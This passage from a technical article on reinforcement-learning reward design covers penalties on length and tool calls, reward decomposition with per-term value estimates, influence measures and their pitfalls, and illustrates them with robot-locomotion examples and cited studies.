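| DDCA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens | 19% |
| DDCA, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 72.5%, 4,182 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens | 26% |
| ACOER, Qwen3-1.7B | 88.8%, 4,091 tokens | 88.4%, 2,134 tokens | 48% |

The DEPO and DDCA figures are averages over four mathematics tests, and the ACOER figures come from one test. Accuracy changed by about a point or less in every row, so a well-designed penalty can remove a good deal of text with little loss of accuracy.

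Even a crude penalty may do little harm. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that applying the same length penalty to every problem reduced accuracy from 81.3 to 80.3 per cent and tokens by 5.9 per cent. Separate length budgets for each problem looked far better in an analysis of stored answers but did worse in training.

### Charging for tool calls

The reward for Verma's search agent had five parts. The agent earned points for overlap between its answer and the reference answer (the F1 score) and for using words from the passages it had retrieved. It lost points for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while exact matches on test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Training later collapsed, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum answer length. The early evaluations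 used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the drop may be unreliable.

Verma then multiplied the four secondary terms by a smooth gate, F1 × sigmoid(F1). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. A partly correct answer therefore still gets some reward from the secondary terms, which it would not get with a strict gate. If F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate is too, and the secondary terms have almost no effect on training. In that case, Verma recommends first training the model on examples or giving partial credit.

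Removing the secondary terms didn't work either. An agent trained on F1 alone made many pointless searches and collapsed by about step 600. Another run, without the gate, didn't collapse but performed worse. Most of Verma's tests of individual terms are unfinished, so they don't show which penalties the agent needed.

A charge for searching can also discourage useful searches, even if it applies only to correct answers. Let p₁ be the accuracy with a search, p₀ the accuracy without one and λ the cost of searching. A search pays only if

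p₁ − p₀ > λ × p₁

Suppose searching raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and carries a penalty of 0.2 on correct answers. The gain is 0.10 and the expected penalty is 0.12, so the policy that maximises reward skips the search and loses ten points of accuracy. *TAR* penalises only searches whose results contributed little to the answer. If this cuts the average penalty on correct answers to a quarter, the expected penalty drops to 0.03 and the search is worthwhile.

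In a similar approach, *Spurious Tool Use* has a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and applies a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary one. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reduces the penalty on prompts where accuracy is low. A moderate penalty improved its results, but very large penalties lowered accuracy.

Gating a bonus on correct answers doesn't guarantee good use of tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. A bonus of 0.1 for using the tool, given only when the answer was correct, increased both the gains and the harm from tool calls. A model can call the tool and answer correctly without the call having helped, so the bonus mostly encouraged more calls.

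### What carries over to robots

For any learner, as in the two-reward model, a reward that the agent can collect every time may outweigh one that it earns only occasionally. The imbalance is worst early in training. A robot can avoid effort by standing still long before it can walk, which is another reason to start with light penalties and increase them as it improves.

The cancellation of small penalty weights does not carry over as directly to walking robots. Most of them train with PPO, which compares each result with a learned value estimate instead of with other attempts at the same task. Many PPO implementations also standardise advantages, but over a large batch of steps from many robots. If some of those robots earn task reward, making the penalty ten times smaller still makes its effect much smaller. If none of them do, standardisation can again cancel out a small weight.

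*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how strong the effect can become in language-model agents trained with GRPO on tasks of about 50 steps. The training pooled the steps of about four attempts before standardising their rewards. When every attempt failed, tiny rewards for single steps produced advantages of 5 to 9 in magnitude, compared with a maximum of 2.65 in a group of eight. Robot training that used this form of GRPO would have the same problem.

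Gating is also riskier for robots than for language models, because a failed attempt can break a gear rather than just waste computing time. If the torque penalty applied only after success, nothing would discourage violent movements during failed attempts. A designer could gate the efficiency penalties but always apply the limits that protect the motors. The designer would also have to define success, which for a robot following a speed command means choosing how much error to accept.

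## What separate value estimates for each reward term reveal

A robot that stands still may be avoiding the penalty for torque or the one for falling. Its total reward doesn't show which, and a designer who guesses wrong will adjust the wrong weight. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate value function for each reward term, so the designer can compare the predicted gains or losses in speed, balance and wear from any action.

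### Why the separate values add up

Suppose the reward has m terms with weights w₁ to wₘ:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

For a given policy, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of term i alone after action a in state s. The value of the whole reward is then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The middle step only changes the order of addition, which is valid because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A single term can be as complicated as the designer likes, but the terms must combine by addition. A gated reward, which multiplies them, doesn't split up this way.

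MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this rule and point out that because the weights stay outside the component values, a designer can recalculate the value of the same policy under other weights without retraining. The recalculated value doesn't predict what the robot would do after retraining with those weights.

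The rule also requires every Qᵢ to describe the same policy. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), broke this condition by estimating each component's value as if the agent would later act to maximize that component alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shows the result in a small grid world with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. One component's estimate was based on the agent going back for the gold and another's on it stepping up to the treasure, so any move that kept the episode going appeared to earn both.

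HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad using little fuel. The agent left its engines off and crashed because that scored better on the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Two other methods learned to land safely with the same reward, so HRA's learning rule was at fault, even though the crash looks like the familiar problem of a robot that falls early to escape its penalties.

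One of those methods was a neural-network version of decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), which Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted from work on multiple agents. It first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, and then moves every component towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)

All components therefore use the same next action. In problems small enough for a table to hold every value, drQ provably converges to the optimal policy and the correct component values.

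### Explaining one choice

Imagine a robot that can take a long stride or a short step. The table gives its component values, with the weights already applied.

| Component | Long stride | Short step | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Balance | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Wear | −6.0 | −3.8 | +2.2 |
| Total | 7.0 | 8.0 | +1.0 |

The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. The robot prefers the short step only because of the wear term, without which the long stride would win by 1.2. Halving the weight on wear would shrink the short step's advantage on that term to 1.1 and reverse the preference, with totals of 10.0 for the long stride and 9.9 for the short step.

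With twenty terms, a full column of differences is hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation therefore lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the table, the disadvantages total 1.5 and the advantage on wear alone is 2.2, so the list contains only wear. If the short step lost 2.3 on speed instead, the list would include both wear and balance, which total 2.5.

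A second list shows why the first one needs all its entries. The designer removes the smallest advantage from the first list, adds up the rest, and finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. In the modified example, removing balance leaves advantages that add up to 2.2. The loss of 2.3 on speed is larger, so speed goes on the second list.

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tested how many reward types are needed to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their agent collected fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, and it had nine reward types, one for each fruit's location and one for lightning. A single reward type was enough to explain the preference for the vast majority of pairs of actions. Robots may need more, because penalties on torque, power and acceleration often change together, so the advantage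 of one action over another would be split among them.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes explanations of a whole policy, a sequence of events and a single action. Reward differences explain single actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component further, by when its reward arrives. A wear value of −6 could come from one hard landing in the next second or from a hundred steps of mild effort, and the designer would fix these differently. Neither method shows which state features a component value depends on. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to fill this gap in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

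Separate value estimates require a reward function that returns its terms separately. If existing code returns only the total, a language model can rewrite it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) includes a prompt for generating both a new version of the function, with one output per component, and a list of short names for the components.

### Learning all the values in one network

MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to robots with continuous actions. Their method, SAC-D, modifies soft actor-critic, in which one neural network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. SAC-D's critic has a separate output for each reward term. Each output learns from its own term, but all share the network's inner layers. The algorithm adds the outputs together to improve the policy. It treats soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions as another reward term.

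The simplest version performed significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic, partly because it took the lower of two critics' estimates for each reward term separately. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower total estimate, because a policy tends to seek out actions that a critic overrates. Suppose one critic predicts 10 for speed and −4 for wear, while the other predicts 8 and −3. Their totals are 6 and 5, so soft actor-critic would use 5. Taking the lower figure for each term gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead takes all its component values from the critic with the lower total.

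The remaining problem was that components interfere with each other in the shared layers. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, episodes rarely ended early, so the critic had few examples of an ending to learn from. Suppose the critic predicts +300 for forward progress and −100 for control effort when the episode suddenly ends. The component errors are then 300 and 100, but the error in the total is only 200 because they partly cancel. These large component errors destabilised training, and SAC-D did much worse than the original algorithm on Ant. The gap was much smaller on a version of the task that never ended early.

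A method called CAGrad fixed most of this by reducing the weight of components whose large errors conflict with the others. With it, SAC-D slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic overall on eight standard tasks, although its scores varied more. Its clearest gain was on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles. The researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such gains. They used soft actor-critic's published settings throughout, which, if anything, favoured the original algorithm.

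Learning separate value estimates slows training. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the original algorithm ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26, less than a sixth of the original speed. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a more efficient solver could narrow the gap.

### The influence of a term on the next action

A large component value doesn't necessarily affect what the agent does. If the robot expects 50 points for survival whichever action it takes, the survival reward doesn't affect its choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure influence, which is how much a component changes the chosen action.

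Ideally, a designer would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without term i. That would take a complete training run for every term, so the researchers compare a single small step of improvement from the current action:

influence of term i = η × ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total value without term i, and η is the size of the step. The symbol ∇ₐ stands for the gradient, which gives the change in action that raises the value fastest, and the double bars measure its length. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ by exactly wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to

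influence of term i = η × ‖wᵢ∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖

Influence is thus the steepness of a component's weighted value around the current action. It doesn't depend on the value's height.

Suppose a robot has two motors, and the weighted gradients are (3, 4) for speed, (−2, 0) for wear and (0.6, 0.8) for balance. Their lengths are 5, 2 and 1. Dividing each length by the total of 8 gives fractional influences of 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent. A designer can plot these shares over one episode to examine particular decisions, or average them over many episodes to see how they change during training.

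In one such plot, from a single run over the obstacle course, forward progress had the most influence on most steps. The fall penalty overtook it when the robot nearly dropped into a pit, and again when the robot came to an obstacle it couldn't pass. There the robot stayed standing because it expected to lose more by falling than it could gain by trying to advance. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that if the obstacle is passable, the agent may need to explore more.

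### A walker that stood still

The same tools explained why Bipedal Walker agents sometimes learned to stand still early in training. The task rewards forward progress and penalises motor effort, head movement and falling. Someone familiar with effort penalties would probably have suspected that the motor effort penalty was the cause.

The component data pointed to the fall penalty, which had much more influence than forward progress at the start of training. Forward progress became the more influential of the two only as the agent improved. Early on, both the predicted and the actual forward reward were close to zero, so in many episodes the robot neither moved nor predicted any reward for moving. An untrained agent making random movements falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the fall penalty long before it learns how much reward walking earns.

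MacGlashan and colleagues tested this diagnosis by changing only the weight on falling, which they raised from 0.01 to 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 training steps, agents with the rising weight made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant weight of 1, across ten trials of each. New influence plots showed that forward progress had the most influence from early on. This is stronger evidence than the plots alone because reducing the suspected cause reduced the problem. However, agents with the constant weight also learned to walk eventually, so the schedule mainly saved time.

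Decomposition makes such schedules easier to use. An ordinary critic estimates the value of the total reward, so its estimates become wrong as soon as a weight changes. SAC-D applies the weights after estimating each component's value, so its critic needs to relearn those values only as the policy changes. The paper reports that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps, but its printed formula, tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)) at training step t, would reach 0.96 in about 5,000 steps, so anyone copying the schedule will need to choose its speed carefully.

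### A lander with a missing input

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues compared the predictions for each reward term with the rewards that followed. The agent landed well and most predictions were accurate. Near the end of an episode, all the predictions flattened, which was correct for most terms but wrong for the landing reward.

The cause was a delay in the simulator, which gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown. The agent's observations don't change in between. With a reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 67 when 40 steps remain and 82 when 20 remain, but a network that receives identical inputs at both moments has to output the same value.

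The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. On 200 new successful landings, the typical error in the landing predictions over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and their correlation with the true values rose from 0.52 to 0.996. The paper doesn't report any improvement in the landings themselves. An ordinary critic would have had the same flaw, but the landing error would have been mixed with the errors of eight other terms.

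Separate value estimates can also reveal impossible predictions. A crash penalty is never positive, so its expected total can't be positive either. Yet the predicted value of crashing oscillated around zero once the agent had learned to land. Capping the training target at zero and penalising positive estimates kept the predictions negative but didn't improve the agent's performance. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much larger positive values for penalties in their HRA agent. They traced the problem to the Adam optimiser, which could produce small positive estimates early in training that then entered later training targets and grew.

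Both groups found that shaping terms, the extra rewards for approaching the pad slowly and upright, dominated the lander's decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined explanations of single choices and saw this even close to the ground, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. MacGlashan and colleagues averaged each term's influence over ten trials and described the result as possible overreliance on shaping. Several other terms never had much influence, so they may be unnecessary or need larger weights. Heavy influence from shaping doesn't prove that the goal is distorted, because a potential-based term can guide every step without changing which policy is best.

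### Separate critics since 2025

PPO's critic normally estimates the value of a state rather than an action, so a designer can't calculate influence from it. Researchers have still given PPO separate critics, mainly to improve training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one critic output per reward term and ranks the terms by priority. When the gradients of two terms conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority gradient, much as PEGrad does for energy.

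Other designs group several reward terms under one critic. *PUMA* (2026) trains a quadruped for parkour with one critic for the task, one for foot placement and one for regularisation. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts to train a legged robot with an arm. This grouping limits what a designer can learn from the value estimates. In the second design, speed tracking and regularisation share a critic, so its estimates can't show whether the penalties caused a slow gait.

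The twist-tracking method also standardises each critic's advantages before adding them. This cancels the overall scale of the weights in that critic's group of reward terms, as GRPO's standardisation does when every answer is wrong. If wear had its own critic, multiplying its weight by ten would have no effect.

*TactileStep* (2026) compares two versions of a simulated humanoid that learns to place its feet gently. One version had separate critics for frequent and infrequent rewards, and the other had a single critic with the same reward terms and training budget. Landing forces were lower with separate critics on all six terrains. The reduction ranged from 7 per cent when dropping off a platform (334 to 311 newtons) to 45 per cent when descending stairs (580 to 321 newtons). If the result holds up, when an impact penalty looks badly weighted, the problem may sometimes be that the critic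 has failed to learn the penalty's value.

In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) compared separate and unified critics on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk and reach. There was only one run with each type of critic, and the two runs also differed in their update rule, reward weights and training schedule. Yardımcı concludes that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the critic.

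*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses separate value estimates in token-level PPO training. The critic has one output for the primary reward and another for the auxiliary reward, and the method combines the two estimates only when it updates the policy. A critic trained on the combined reward would not show how much each reward contributed.

### Logging each term

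A designer who doesn't want to change the learning algorithm can simply record the average of each reward term during training. Here is an invented log of a robot learning to stand still:

| Average per step | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Torque penalty | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.01 |

The total reward improves steadily, but the log shows that all of the improvement came from a smaller penalty, while the task reward fell almost to zero. A log records only what the robot did, whereas component values also estimate how much of each reward term would follow from actions it didn't take.

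Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave logs of the individual reward terms to a language model that rewrites the reward. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and wrote 16 reward functions. Each had to return both the total reward and its individual terms. The system trained a policy on each function with PPO and selected the function with the best task score. It then gave GPT-4 the history of every term, along with the task score and episode length, and asked for 16 improved versions. A full search had five rounds.

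The prompt advised the model to rewrite the whole function if success stayed near zero in the log. If a term hardly changed, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it, because training can't optimise it as written. If a term was much larger than the others, the model should scale it down.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. To test whether the logs helped, Ma and colleagues removed them and gave the model only the task score. The average normalised score across the nine tasks tested fell by 28.6 per cent, with the largest drops on the more complicated robots, so the logs did help the model find better rewards. But the task scores measured things such as distance, speed error or success, and none included effort, so the experiment can't show whether the model would strike a good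 balance between performance and wear.

A successor, *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also calculates how much credit to give each reward term. Between rounds, a language model adds, edits and deletes terms in a pool. A term's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the term's value tracked task performance during training. If a round goes badly, the system returns to the previous pool. On 17 tasks, *MLREF* outperformed the strongest earlier methods by 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation.

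The correlation could work against effort penalties. As a robot learns to run, its torque usually rises, so the penalty grows more negative while performance improves. This makes the correlation negative, so a useful limit on wear would lose credit for the period when the robot needed it. The language model's judgement might compensate, but nothing in the task scores would lead it to do so.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, investigated why feedback helps. Their system trains an agent briefly, checks for warning signs and uses a language model to repair the reward. One rule flags a possible exploit when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 per cent with no added reward to 97.6 per cent with repaired rewards.

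Much of the gain came from general advice, since the model recovered a large part of it when given a fixed list of common faults and no diagnosis of the current run. In a stricter comparison, both versions had the same advice, but only one could revise its reward after seeing results. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating four rewards and choosing the best was also competitive.

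The warning rules failed on simulated runners, which have no recorded moment of success. An agent that ran well had a high reward but a success rate of zero, so one rule flagged it as an exploit and the language model tried to repair a reward that worked. Wang and colleagues replaced that rule with one that tracks the trend in total return. This removed these false alarms but did not reliably improve running.

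## What splitting a reward into components can hide

Separate value estimates for each reward component describe the agent's current behavior. Designers usually want to know things like how a heavier wear penalty would change that behavior, or which term made the robot overly cautious. Even accurate component values can mislead them about those questions, and some training methods produce inaccurate ones.

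### New weights, old behaviour

Recalculating the total value for new weights takes seconds, but the result can favor the wrong action. For example, a robot at a fork can climb a ramp or take a flat detour. At the top of the ramp, it can run or walk.

| Plan | Task return | Wear | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, then run | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Ramp, then walk | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 |
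| Detour | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

After training at a weight of 0.5, the robot climbs the ramp and then runs, so its component values for the ramp, 10 for the task and 8 for wear, are based only on running. A robot retrained at a weight of 1 would still climb the ramp, but would then walk. The old values wrongly suggest that it would take the detour, because at the new weight they give the ramp a score of 2 (10 − 8) and the detour a score of 3.

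MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of SAC-D. To see the new behaviour, the designer has to retrain at the new weight, or at least continue training from the old policy. The recalculated values do indicate the first change, because at the top of the ramp walking has a value of 4 and running has a value of 2. But that change alters the value of climbing the ramp, and the designer compared the ramp with the detour using the old value.

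They also warn that component values are less closely linked to behaviour when an algorithm trains the policy on observed returns instead of a learned Q function. PPO relies heavily on observed returns.

### Large values that decide nothing

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm to pick up cubes, leave bowls, and prefer colours near the purple end of the rainbow. One network estimated the value of colour and another the value of shape. Their simplest way to explain a choice is to name the component with the highest value. The figures below come from their example and cover three points the arm could have picked.

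| Point | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen point, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Runner-up, on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Third point, on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

By the simple rule, colour contributed most to the choice. But the runner-up scored higher on colour, so the chosen point beat it only on shape. The chosen point beat the red cube on colour, despite scoring lower on shape. Because the explanation depends on the alternative, a designer should compare the differences between actions rather than the sizes of the components.

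Lu and colleagues also calculate such differences, but their printed example gives the shape difference from the runner-up as −0.09 instead of +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen point would score lower than the runner-up on both components and still have the higher total.

The sizes of the rewards are also a poor guide to what an agent prefers. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent trained on these rewards without further weighting concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many. The researchers determined each agent's preferences by examining its Q-values and actions over several full games.

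### Terms that balance at the optimum

Influence, which depends on a component's gradient, avoids this mistake, but it becomes hard to interpret once training has succeeded. The derivation below applies MacGlashan and colleagues' formula to an invented one-step task.

Let the action a be how hard a motor pushes. The task reward is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1, and the weighted wear penalty is −wa². The total is highest where its slope is zero:

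−2(a − 1) − 2wa = 0, so a = 1/(1 + w)

At this action, the slope of the task reward is 2(1 − a) = 2w/(1 + w), and the slope of the wear penalty is −2wa = −2w/(1 + w). The slopes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so each term has a fractional influence of 50 per cent, whatever the weight.

| | w = 0.1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Slope of the task reward | +0.18 | +1.60 |
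| Slope of the wear penalty | −0.18 | −1.60 |
| Fractional influence of wear | 50% | 50% |
| Change in the best action without the wear penalty | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Fractional influence is the same in both cases, even though the motor pushes almost as hard as the task requires in the first and less than half as hard in the second.

Whatever the formula, the gradients of all the components add up to zero at any smooth peak. Each share must therefore be half when there are two components, and no share can exceed half when there are more, because the other gradients together have to cancel it.

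Real policies are often not at such a peak. If the motor in the first case could push no harder than 0.8, the slopes would be 0.4 and −0.16, and the task would have 71 per cent of the influence. The task's share can be even larger early in training. At a = 0.1 and the same weight, the slopes are 1.8 and −0.02, which gives the task 99 per cent. If the shares of two terms drift towards half during training, the policy may just be approaching its optimum. The plots are therefore more informative early in training, which is when MacGlashan and colleagues used them to diagnose why the walker stood still.

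Raw influence, before division by the total, does differ between the two cases. It is 0.18 times the step size in the first and 1.6 times in the second. Raw magnitudes can be informative, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, but they also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes raw influence ten times larger without changing the best action.

The formula approximates an ideal comparison between the best policies with and without a component. That comparison gives 0.09 and 0.80 here, but it requires a training run for each component. MacGlashan and colleagues' derivation also includes an intermediate version that needs less computation, in which the designer keeps the learned values and searches for the action with the highest total, once with the component and once without. In the one-step task, this gives exactly the same results. In a longer task, it has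 the same weakness as the recalculated values at the fork, because it assumes the old behaviour from the next step onwards. The critic may also be unreliable about actions that the robot seldom takes.

The search can also detect a sudden drop in reward that a local gradient misses. Suppose that, with w = 0.1, any push above 0.7 topples the robot and reduces the reward by 100 points. The fall penalty is constant immediately around a push of 0.69, so its gradient and influence there are both zero. But removing the penalty would raise the best push to 0.91.

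### Components that assume different futures

Hybrid reward architecture (HRA), whose agent pushed against a wall below the treasure, adds up component values based on different assumptions about the agent's future behaviour. Here is a simpler case with a wear penalty.

Suppose a robot can deliver a light parcel, for a net reward of 5 after the wear penalty, or go to a heavy crate. At the crate it can push, for a task reward of 10 and a wear penalty of 8, or rest, with no reward or penalty. The best it can do at the crate is therefore a net reward of 2. But if each component's value is calculated as if the robot will then do whatever is best for that component alone, the task value is 10, from pushing, and the wear value is 0, from resting. Their sum is 10, more than the parcel's 5, so the robot goes to the crate.

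Once there, the robot doesn't push. With a discount factor of 0.9, resting for one step has a task value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the task component is calculated as if the robot will push at the next step. Resting has a wear value of 0, so its total is 9, while pushing immediately scores only 10 − 8 = 2. The comparison is the same at every step, so the robot rests indefinitely and earns nothing.

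The error comes from swapping the order of two operations. For any set of plans,

highest (task + wear) ≤ highest task + highest wear

and the two sides differ when no single plan is best for both. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove that separately optimised values are too high wherever the components disagree about the best action. They call a state where the agent would rather stay put an attractor. In their smallest example, an agent can reach either of two goals, and reaching one ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1, going to one scores 1, while waiting scores γ for each goal, or 2γ in total. Waiting wins whenever γ is above one half.

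They observed the same thing in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 1 point for each fruit and a penalty of 10 for touching a ghost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player walked to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost optimally. The game has no penalty for movement, so an effort penalty could not have caused the player to stay still.

Lowering the discount factor doesn't help a robot designer much. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), every move is reversible and no reward is negative. With four actions, the limit is one third, far below the 0.99 common in robot training. The proof also doesn't cover effort penalties, because they are negative rewards.

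Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed a better remedy more than a decade before HRA. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they gave each of several subagents its own reward and let a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest total value. The whole agent becomes optimal if each subagent learns with Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, but not if each uses Q-learning and assumes its own best next action. Laroche and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which every component evaluates the policy that the whole agent follows, and prove that it leads to the optimal policy if every component's learner observes the full state.

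Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), who designed HRA, state in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that acting on the sum is generally not optimal. They accepted this in return for values that are easier to learn. Their best results came from another version, in which each component estimates the future reward of a player that moves at random. Because these estimates all describe the same random player, they add up to that player's total expected reward. This version did best on a fruit-collecting task, and a refined form scored 25,304 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15,693 for a human player.

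An agent can score highly even when such components explain its behavior poorly. A ghost is much more dangerous to a random player than to a skilled one, so the ghost components exaggerate the risk. In an early version, the score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell, because the ghost values outweighed the others when only a few pellets remained. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values of the edible objects and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. After these changes, the components no longer added up to the random player's expected return.

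Some later papers report that training components separately does not reduce performance, or even improves it. Septon and colleagues used HRA with each component updated individually, and argued that making the agent more explainable this way should not reduce performance. They cite the Ms. Pac-Man result, but that came from the random-player version. More direct evidence is their finding that a simulated highway driver learned about as well with HRA as without it. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave an agent a separate Q-learner for each of several needs it had to balance. Compared with a single network, this agent needed less externally imposed exploration, learned from less data and coped better with unfamiliar conditions.

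These findings are consistent with Russell and Zimdars's result, which concerns the policy that learning eventually reaches. A single network may learn so slowly that a flawed but faster method outperforms it within any realistic amount of training. But good performance is weak evidence that the component values are accurate, since an agent with inflated values can still choose well as long as the best action ranks first.

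Separate networks do not cause the problem by themselves either. Lu and colleagues trained one network per component for their robot arm, but they updated every network using the same next action, as in drQ. The arm chose correctly 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for ordinary Q-learning.

A designer can detect the fault by running the policy from a given state and comparing the actual return with the sum of the predictions. At the crate, the predictions sum to 10 and the return is 0. The designer can also check the training code to see which next action each component's update uses.

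### How the grouping changes the answer

Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward function can be split into components in infinitely many ways. Adding a quantity to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged, so an agent trained on the total would behave the same, even though a chart of the components could look completely different.

When a single reward component combines a bonus with a penalty, the two can cancel out. Mahankali and colleagues' energy term, λ × (200 − power), is zero at a steady 200 watts. With λ = 0.005, that zero is the sum of a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 1 at every step. A designer who saw only the zero might delete the term as inactive, which would remove both an incentive to stay upright and the penalty on power use.

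Splitting a reward by sign can also hide a penalty. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that learns one value function for non-negative rewards and another for negative ones, because it takes logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. If a step brings a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 2, the total reward is +1, so the value function for negative rewards receives 0 for that step.

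Grouping reward terms also changes their shares of the influence. Suppose a robot with two motors has gradients of (3, 4) for speed, (−3, 0) for torque and (0, −4) for power. Their lengths are 5, 3 and 4, so speed has 42 per cent of the influence, torque 25 and power 33. If the designer merges torque and power into one effort component, that component's gradient is (−3, −4), which has length 5. Speed and effort now have 50 per cent each, although nothing about the robot has changed. It is safer to record each reward term in the code separately and combine terms only for display.

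When someone splits a reward into components after training, the components' names may also not match what they measure. In *TalkToAgent*, a language model splits an existing reward function into named parts. One task is to control two pumps that feed four water tanks, and the reward penalises squared errors in two of the water levels and the squared change in pump voltage from one step to the next. The paper calls the voltage term a penalty on control effort, and a generated explanation accordingly states that the agent "sacrifices some control effort" in the short term. But a pump running steadily at full voltage would incur no penalty from this term, so an engineer worried about wear could see a low value and wrongly conclude that the pumps were hardly working.

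A designer can catch arithmetic errors by running the rewritten function on recorded steps and comparing its total with the original reward, but this won't reveal a misleading name. To check a name, the designer can change only the quantity it refers to and watch the component. If the voltage rises and stays high, this "effort" penalty appears for one step and then returns to zero, because it depends on the change in voltage. The researchers judged the explanations qualitatively, so their experiments don't show how often such names mislead people.

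### One event behind several curves

A correct and well-named split can still separate effects that have the same cause. In the tank system, the errors in the two water levels are separate terms, but the pumps affect both. When the researchers temporarily reversed the control action, the first level initially moved less in the wrong direction, but the second moved more. The component curves alone wouldn't show that these changes had the same cause.

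An early fall has the same effect on a walking robot. Take a healthy robot that earns 1 in task reward and causes 0.4 units of wear per step for 100 steps, and compare it with two faulty ones:

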